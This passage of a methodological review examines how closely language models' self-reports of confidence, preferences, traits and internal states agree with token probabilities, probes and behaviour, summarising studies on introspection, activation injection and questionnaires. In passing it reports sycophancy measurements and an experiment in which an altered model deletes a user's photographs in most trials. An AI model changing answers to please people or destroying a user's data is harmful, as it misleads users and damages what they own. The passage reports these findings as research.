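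The study also asked models to rate their confidence in answers they were given. On trivia questions, they gave the standard spelling of a correct answer 11 points more confidence than another accepted form. Across all the datasets, they gave a correct answer only about 6 points more than a plausible wrong one. The choice of accepted spelling thus affected stated confidence more than correctness did, which would widen any limits of agreement.

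The researchers released their prompts, labels and model outputs, so anyone could calculate limits of agreement between stated confidence and token score. Comparing stated confidence with a success rate would require new data, because the study collected only one answer per prompt.

### Confidence in translated words

Researchers sometimes describe a measure of association in words that suggest agreement. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) introduced "confidence-probability alignment" and measured it with Spearman's correlation. GPT-4 had the highest average correlation in their study, 0.42.

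*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* applied the same statistic to translations from English into five languages by two models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B. The test set had 534 sentences per language, and human annotators had already marked the translation errors. In separate prompts that didn't mention who had made the translation, the researchers asked each model for its confidence in individual words or tokens, either as a number from 0 to 1 or as one of six verbal labels. They also asked the models to list doubtful passages. They compared the models' answers with the probability of each token and with the entropy of the distribution it came from, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely.

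The average correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.17. The table gives the figures for Aya23 first and Llama3-70B second:

| Measure of confidence | Correlation with token probability | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Number for each word | 0.13, 0.16 | 0.26, 0.24 |
| Verbal label for each word | 0.05, 0.12 | 0.12, 0.09 |
| Number for each token | −0.07, 0.08 | 0.48, 0.23 |
| Verbal label for each token | −0.03, −0.04 | 0.25, 0.09 |
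| Token probability | | 0.15, 0.10 |
| Entropy, rescaled | | 0.06, 0.05 |

Numbers for whole words correlated most strongly with token probability, but verbal labels were closer to actual accuracy. A researcher who chose a wording by its correlation with token probability would have picked one with more than twice the calibration error of the verbal labels.

Even the best ECEs are less impressive than they look, because a program that gave every token a confidence of 95% would have an average ECE of about 0.03, lower than any method in the table, and would find no errors. The 95% figure comes from a baseline that marked tokens as wrong at random, at the usual error rate. Its average F1 scores (a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct) were 0.04 and 0.06. For such a baseline, the F1 score roughly equals the error rate, so about 95% of the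 tokens were right.

An agreement analysis could subtract token probability from the confidence a model stated for each word, since both run from 0 to 1. Entropy would first have to be converted to that scale. The points on the plot would form stripes, because every number the models gave was a multiple of 0.1, and about 97% of Aya23's numbers for words were multiples of 0.2. Tokens from the same sentence are related, so the researcher should resample whole sentences to estimate the uncertainty. As with other free-form answers, acceptable alternatives split the probability, so the mean difference would not show whether the models misstate their confidence.

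### Stated and fitted decision weights

The decision-weight study described earlier has a stronger result. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices, 50 for each fictional character, without showing the models the hidden weights. The weights fitted to new choices correlated with the hidden ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had largely learned the preferences. They then compared the fitted weights with the average of up to ten reports per character.

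These correlations were 0.54 and 0.50. To see whether training could improve the reports, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. As a control, they asked the original models, which had never learned the preferences, and those reports correlated with the fitted weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. General knowledge of what people like therefore can't explain the results, but this doesn't settle whether the models were introspecting.

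The published figures can't be turned into limits of agreement, because the researchers standardised the stated and fitted weights. As an illustration, suppose both sets had an SD of 57.7, which is the SD of values spread evenly between −100 and 100, and the same mean. The limits would then be ±1.96 × 57.7 × √[2(1 − r)]:

| | GPT-4o: r | Illustrative limits | GPT-4o-mini: r | Illustrative limits |
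|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10 | ±152 | −0.01 | ±161 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | ±108 | 0.50 | ±113 |
| After training on correct reports | 0.74 | ±82 | 0.75 | ±80 |

Even after training, a model's stated weight of 40 would be compatible with a fitted weight anywhere from −42 to 100. If stated and fitted weights were both normally distributed around zero, an r of 0.74 would mean that they had the same sign for about 77% of attributes. Plunkett and colleagues cite correlations of up to about 0.80 for people reporting their own weights, which would give limits of agreement of ±72 on the same assumptions. The trained models are close to this best human result, but neither the models' reports nor people's would be accurate enough to replace weights estimated from choices.

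Noise in the fitted weights explains only part of the gap. For GPT-4o, the fitted weights had a correlation of 0.84 with the hidden weights. If the noise is unrelated to the hidden weights, it can't have reduced a perfect correlation below 0.84. Correcting for it would raise the correlation of 0.54 to at most 0.64, and the correlation of 0.74 to at most 0.88.

The scaling may also have lowered the correlations. The overall size of fitted weights depends on how consistently a model chooses, and the researchers standardised the weights of all the characters together. If a model chose more consistently for some characters than for others, the pooled correlation would be below 1 even if the model reported relative importance perfectly.

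A reanalysis could avoid this by converting the stated and fitted weights for each character into shares of their total. According to the paper, its code and data are on GitHub. If the data include the individual choices and reports, a researcher could calculate the differences between the stated and fitted shares, derive limits of agreement, and resample whole characters to estimate the uncertainty of those limits. The spread of the ten reports would show how precise a single report is.

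This could also show what the training changed. The correct reports used the full scale from −100 to 100, so the models may have learned how widely to spread their numbers as well as which attributes matter most. Standardising hides any improvement in spread. Training also improved reports about preferences the models already had, with the correlation for 100 new characters rising from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

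### Questionnaires and behaviour in four tasks

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in 11 models. The questionnaire followed the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts an action from attitudes and intentions towards that specific action. One item asks whether the model intends to flip cards carefully in a particular card game. For each model and task, the researchers collected about 54 pairs of questionnaire scores and outcomes by varying the temperature, the random seed, the system prompt and the version of the questionnaire.

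| Task | Outcome | r, same conversation | r, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Brier score and change in confidence on review | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Share of answers changed after hearing another opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | Average number of cards flipped | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | Score on a word-association test | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The average correlation within a conversation was 0.25, or 0.40 without the implicit-bias task. The researchers had reason to treat that task separately, because people's explicit views also correlate weakly, and sometimes negatively, with their scores on such tests. Neither average describes the individual tasks well. The correlations also varied widely between models, from 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

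For sycophancy, the correlation between questionnaire scores and behaviour disappeared when the two were measured in separate conversations. To find out why, the researchers checked how consistent each measure was between the shared and separate conversations. The questionnaire scores correlated at 0.59 between the two arrangements, but the behaviour correlated at −0.02. In Qwen 235B, the behaviour correlated at −0.96, a reversal too strong to be noise. The questionnaire seems to have changed the behaviour it was meant to predict. For implicit bias, where the correlation between questionnaire scores and behaviour barely changed, the behaviour correlated at 0.98 between the two arrangements.

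The last column is the most relevant for predicting how a model will behave in a new conversation. Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and LLaMA 3.3 70B, had an overall correlation clearly above zero there. Giving the models detailed personas made their questionnaire answers more consistent between conversations, but it didn't restore the correlation in any of the other nine.

None of these results could be expressed as limits of agreement, because the questionnaire and the behaviour don't share a unit. A score of 4 for the intention to flip cards carefully doesn't correspond to any number of cards. Kocielnik and colleagues convert all the outcomes to a scale from 1 to 5 to display them together, but this doesn't create a shared unit, since the result depends on which outcomes they set as 1 and 5. A prediction interval is possible, and would be about 26% narrower than one that ignored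 the questionnaire if r is 0.67, and about 12% narrower if r is 0.47.

### Twenty-five models and their human raters

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used a questionnaire written for language models. Each model answered 300 items 30 times, and the answers yielded five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The study then collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. For each trait, it compared the models' questionnaire scores with their average human ratings.

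The mean correlation between the models' self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings lowered it somewhat. Their reliability ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, so the highest possible correlation was between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, or 71% of its maximum, but with only 25 models its interval included zero. The result for guardedness is stronger evidence of a real gap between self-reports and ratings, because the raters were most consistent about this trait, yet its correlation was −0.14.

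Poor ratings are also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because self-reports agreed little better with simple counts. For example, self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with words per reply. Questionnaire format had a large effect too. Items that asked about a tendency directly and items that described a scenario ranked the models in unrelated orders (mean r of −0.07), even though both types targeted the same tendencies.

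For individual models, the study plots questionnaire scores and human ratings as z-scores. Llama 4 Maverick rated its own guardedness 0.32 SD below the average for the 25 models, while human raters put it 1.92 SD above. Z-scores only give a model's position relative to the others, so they can't show whether Llama 4 Maverick understated its guardedness in absolute terms.

The choice of comparison measure also affected the result. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of three judge models but at only 0.18 with the human raters' ratings. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the study describes it as suggestive. Still, a researcher who used only judge models would have reached a much more favourable conclusion.

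### Asking in the unit of the outcome

Researchers could make many of these comparisons suitable for an agreement analysis by asking the model to predict the outcome itself:

| Behaviour | Prediction to ask for | Comparison measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Average number of cards it will flip per round | Average number flipped |
| Sycophancy | Percentage of answers it will change after hearing another opinion | Percentage changed |
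| Verbosity | Number of words in its reply to a given request | Word count |
| Disclaimers | Percentage of replies that will contain one | Percentage that do |

The prediction and the behaviour should come from separate conversations so the prediction can't influence the behaviour. A model may also need a full description of the task, since it can't predict how many cards it will flip unless it knows the rules.

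Fleming and Lau point out that if a person rates their own memory once, from 1 to 10, the rating can't show whether they are generally too modest or unable to tell good performance from bad. A single overall prediction from a model has the same limitation. Suppose a model predicts that its replies will average 150 words, and they average 300. If it predicts the length of its replies to 100 different requests, a researcher can find out whether the predictions are always about half the actual length, which doubling them would fix, or have little to do with the length of each reply.

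## What close agreement does and does not show about introspection

People can use a reliable confidence number without knowing how the model produced it, but researchers need to know this to judge whether the model introspects. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for introspection. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state were different. The state must influence the description internally, so a model that infers its state by reading its own earlier output doesn't qualify. The model must also represent that it is in that state, and not just turn the state directly into words.

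Agreement statistics test only the first of Lindsey's criteria for introspection, which is that the self-report is accurate. A model can meet this criterion without introspecting. In Lindsey's example, a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without examining its own architecture.

### Close agreement without introspection

A self-report and an internal measure can agree because both depend on the prompt. For example, a long calculation may lower the token probability of a model's answer. The model could also state low confidence without drawing on its own probabilities, because people often make mistakes in long calculations.

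Training can also produce accurate reports that don't depend on the state they describe. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report the activation of a single neuron at a particular word, using a small added output layer. On new text, the reports correlated strongly with the actual activations. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value with a random one while the model was running. The correlation between the reports and the new values reached 0.86 for some neurons in an early layer, but for neurons in late layers it was usually no better than chance. The models had learned to infer the neuron's usual value from other signals, which the researchers call "causal bypass". Including replaced values in the training removed most of the problem, but the ability to report activations didn't extend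 to neurons or layers outside the training.

Two measures can also share an error. Suppose a common misconception raises both the stated confidence and the token probability of a wrong answer. If T is the true chance of success and c is the shared error, then

token probability = T + c + e₁

stated confidence = T + c + e₂

Subtracting one measure from the other cancels their shared error, c, and leaves only the difference between their separate errors, e₂ − e₁. If c has an SD of 15 points and each separate error has an SD of 3, the limits of agreement are only ±8.3 points, although each measure is typically off by about 15. Comparing either measure with the success rate over repeated attempts would reveal the shared error.

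### Introspection without close agreement

A self-report can also be grounded without being close. In this invented example, a researcher changes a model's activations so that an internal measure rises from 50% to 65%, and leaves the prompt unchanged:

| | Internal measure (%) | Model A's report (%) | Model B's report (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| After the change | 65 | 50 | 85 |

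Before the activations are altered, model A's report matches the internal measure exactly and model B's is 20 points too high. But only model B's report responds to the internal state, and subtracting 20 would correct it. Model A would have ranked higher in a study that never altered the activations.

### Prediction by another model

If a model has access to facts about itself that outsiders lack, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same evidence. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2025) with questions about short answers, such as the second character of the model's reply to a given prompt. They trained one model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same number and kind of examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested both on types of task not included in the training.

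Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2%. For GPT-3.5, however, the advantage was only 0.8 points, and models did poorly at predicting properties of longer outputs, such as the name of a story's main character.

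Other studies found no advantage in self-prediction. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These figures are weak evidence by themselves, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have scored about the same. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen judged the correctness of both models' answers more accurately than Llama did, which the researchers attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge.

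*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations written by different models did, including stronger ones.

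The type of question may account for some of the disagreement. The second character of a model's reply depends on that model's habits, but the reply's chance of being right depends largely on how hard the question is, which other models can also judge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) instead uses the actual behaviour of other models as its baseline. If other models' behaviour predicts a model's behaviour as well as its self-report does, the self-report may describe language models in general.

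### Comparing the errors of self-reports and outside predictions

Most of these studies score predictions as right or wrong, but Binder and colleagues also measured closeness. They sampled both the behaviour and the predictions 20 times per prompt and compared the percentages. On one task, Llama's mean absolute deviation was 23.0 before training and 8.7 after training on its own behaviour, against 21.3 for cross-prediction. Llama improved less on other properties. Mean absolute deviation doesn't separate bias from scatter, and scatter matters more in this kind of test.

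Suppose a model and an outside predictor both estimate the model's chance of success on the same 200 questions:

| | Bias | SD of differences | Limits of agreement | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own report | 20 | 8 | 4.3 to 35.7 | 21.5 |
| Outside predictor | 0 | 15 | −29.4 to 29.4 | 15.0 |

The outside predictor has the smaller overall error, so it is the better choice if nobody can correct the model's reports. But once the researcher removes the bias from the model's reports, they are nearly twice as precise as the outside predictor's predictions. They contain information about individual questions that the outside predictor missed.

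Before comparing the scatter, the researcher should also remove any proportional bias by fitting a separate conversion for each predictor and testing it on new questions.

Noise in the success rates doesn't bias this comparison, because it adds the same variance to both sets of differences. With 20 attempts per question and an error SD of 8.9 points, the two SDs would rise to about 12.0 and 17.4, but the gap between their squares would still be 161.

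A model's self-report being more precise than an outside predictor is evidence of self-access only if the predictor is equally capable and had the same information. If the two are equally precise, the self-report may still be grounded, since the predictor may be able to infer what the model reads from its own state.

### Classifiers that see only the text

An outside predictor can be a simple classifier rather than a language model. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether such classifiers could match the results of two supposed demonstrations of introspection without access to the models' internal processing.

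In one of these, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models a claim that contradicted a known fact, such as Rome being the capital of France. They measured how strongly each model's activations favoured the fact and the claim, sorted the measurements into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level after seeing 30 examples. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on just the initial word vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome":

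| Model and quantity predicted | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B, strength of the fact | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3-70B, strength of the claim | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3-27B, strength of the fact | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3-27B, strength of the claim | 42% | 50% |

The comparison shows that a model could have reached these scores without introspection. It doesn't establish that the models used the same cues as the classifiers, since the classifiers may have learned from as many as 450 examples.

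In the other demonstration, Ji-An and colleagues asked models to predict the scores of a probe fitted to ethical and unethical actions. Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels before fitting the probe, so its direction was unrelated to the meaning of the text. The models' accuracy then fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common answer.

For a numerical self-report, a researcher can predict the internal measure from features of the text, subtract the prediction, and test whether the self-report tracks the remainder. The predictor has to be fairly simple, because running the model on the text would give every activation exactly and leave no remainder.

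### Changing the activations and watching the report

Changing the state directly is a better test of grounding. Lindsey told Claude models that a thought might be injected, added directions for concepts such as "dust" or "poetry" to their activations, and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. Adding the same directions during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not produce more "yes" answers, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

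A general bias towards "yes" can explain apparent detection of injected thoughts in some smaller models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections raised the probability of "yes" at least as much for factual questions whose answer is no as for the question about injected thoughts. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) avoided this bias by asking which of two sentences had the stronger injection. Llama 3.1 8B answered more accurately when the difference in strength was larger, but only for injections in early layers.

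Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not change its activations. Two models that could detect injections, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported injections in these trials too. When the researchers added a separate answer option for a manipulated prompt, neither model reliably distinguished prompt manipulation from injection, so the models may have detected only that something was unusual.

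*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models report a direction associated with pain. Ferrara added the direction while a model completed a neutral task, then asked the model what had changed. The controls included runs with nothing added, random directions that disrupted the output equally, and a condition in which the model saw only the text of its own altered answer. In 106 of 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and strength, re-applying the direction never led to a correct report that the text alone did not. Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials.

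The information was still present in the models. A probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, and further training enabled the smaller models to report the state on every new task. The direction also changed behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and in 16% to 29% with the sadness direction.

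In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe could detect inside a model with what the model could report over the course of training. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one it was. Early in training, the probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model guessed at the chance level of 11.1%. By the end, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Even before training, when the model's weights were random, the probe scored 37.2%. The alteration therefore leaves a trace so easy to read that a correct answer doesn't require any general ability to inspect internal states. A wrong answer may also be weak evidence about that ability, because the fully trained model scored only 37.7% when the researchers altered a different layer.

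Atkinson and colleagues tested for grounding by checking whether a model used the same parts of its network to make choices and to report its preferences. They compared 32 pairs of models. All the models made choices well, but only one in each pair reported its preferences accurately. The average similarity between the parts used for the two tasks was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Accuracy and grounding went together here, unlike in Tang and colleagues' first experiment, possibly because Atkinson and colleagues never trained the models on self-reports. Accuracy seems to be better evidence of grounding when nobody has trained the model to give the right answer, especially if a control like the base-model test on decision weights rules out general knowledge as the explanation.

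None of these tests settles whether a model meets Lindsey's fourth criterion, and Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence that it does. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some size. That report would be accurate and grounded, but few people would call it introspection.

### Whether the report moves by the right amount

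Most injection studies test only whether the report changes in the right direction. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence rose roughly in proportion to the strength of a direction added to the model's activations. That strength is a multiple of the researchers' own vector, so it doesn't determine how much the confidence should rise. The model also wasn't solving the problem while the researchers added the direction. The result therefore shows that the direction controls the confidence the model states, but not that this confidence tracks the model's chance of being right.

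Testing the amount requires a shared unit. The researcher can measure the success rate p over many attempts before and after altering the activations, ask for the stated chance of success q both times, and calculate

error in the change = (q₂ − q₁) − (p₂ − p₁)

Comparing changes in the stated chance of success with changes in the actual success rate cancels out any fixed bias. The changes can still differ in size when they are perfectly correlated. If three alterations raise the success rate by 5, 10 and 20 points and the stated chance by 2, 4 and 8, the correlation between the changes is 1, but the slope is 0.4 and the errors are −3, −6 and −12 points. If an alteration changes the stated chance but not the success rate, it has changed the statement without changing what the statement is supposed to describe.

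Tang and colleagues' models report a neuron's value on the neuron's own scale, so the reports and the actual values already share a unit. They evaluate the reports by correlation, which can be high even if the reports change only half as much as the neuron's value. A regression of the reported values on the inserted ones would reveal this, and limits of agreement would show the typical size of the errors.

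Each change includes the noise from two reports, so estimating an average shift takes many questions. Reports can also start too close to the end of the scale to move much. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) tried to raise confidence on a scale from 0 to 9, but answers that started in the upper half of the confidence ratings had too little room to rise. The researchers therefore analysed the shifts separately by starting confidence.

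In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, adding a confidence direction just after the answer changed the later rating, but adding it one token further on did not. This also suggests that the effect was not just a general disturbance, which would probably have changed the rating in both cases.

### Two fallible instruments

One objection to all these comparisons is that neither a token probability nor a probe score is a gold standard. If a self-report disagrees with a probe, the probe may be wrong.

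Bland and Altman designed their method for two fallible instruments, because quantities such as stroke volume are difficult or dangerous to measure directly. When there are only single readings from two such instruments, Taffé and colleagues accept the method only if there is no proportional bias and the two error variances are equal and constant. A self-report and a token probability are unlikely to meet those conditions, so the researcher needs repeated readings.

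This reply works when both instruments measure the same quantity. Cardiologists have physiological reasons to think that dye and electrical impedance measurements both reflect the volume of blood the heart pumps. *A multivariate hierarchical Bayesian approach to measuring agreement* defines validity as the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to. Agreement analysis assesses reproducibility, so evidence of validity must come from elsewhere.

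### When the two measures may not share a quantity

Experiments also support the earlier point that stated confidence and token probability have different meanings. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined the activations of Gemma 3 27B just before it answered. The activations explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in a calibrated confidence derived from token probabilities. After accounting for the token-based measure, the activations explained a further 27% of the variance in stated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence was usually a better predictor of whether a model would decline to answer than of whether its answer was right. The token-based measure predicted both about equally well. A gap between the two measures could therefore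 reflect the difference between commitment and correctness rather than an error in either measure.

The problem is worse for emotional states. Ferrara's null result could mean that the models can't report pain, or that the direction doesn't represent pain. When the models completed the phrase "I feel:" at the strength used in earlier work, nine of ten completions contained words such as "guilty" or "ashamed". None of the 160 completions across all directions and strengths mentioned physical pain, so "pain" may have been the wrong answer to expect. A wrong label can't fully explain the null result, however, because Qwen2.5-32B also reported no change in all 17,640 of its responses without the adapter.

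Martorell and Bianchi found that adding mood directions to the activations moved the ratings as expected, but that a rating often correlated more strongly with another concept's probe than with its own. The ratings therefore respond to internal states, but not specifically to the state the question asks about. A researcher can test for specificity by correlating every rating with every probe and checking whether each rating correlates most strongly with its own. If it doesn't, close agreement after a conversion would be hard to interpret.

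Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by asking about something they control. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models wrote a sentence at a high or low temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, and then judged whether the temperature had been high or low. Other models made the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence. The researchers knew the true temperature, so they could score both the self-reports and the other models' judgements without a probe.
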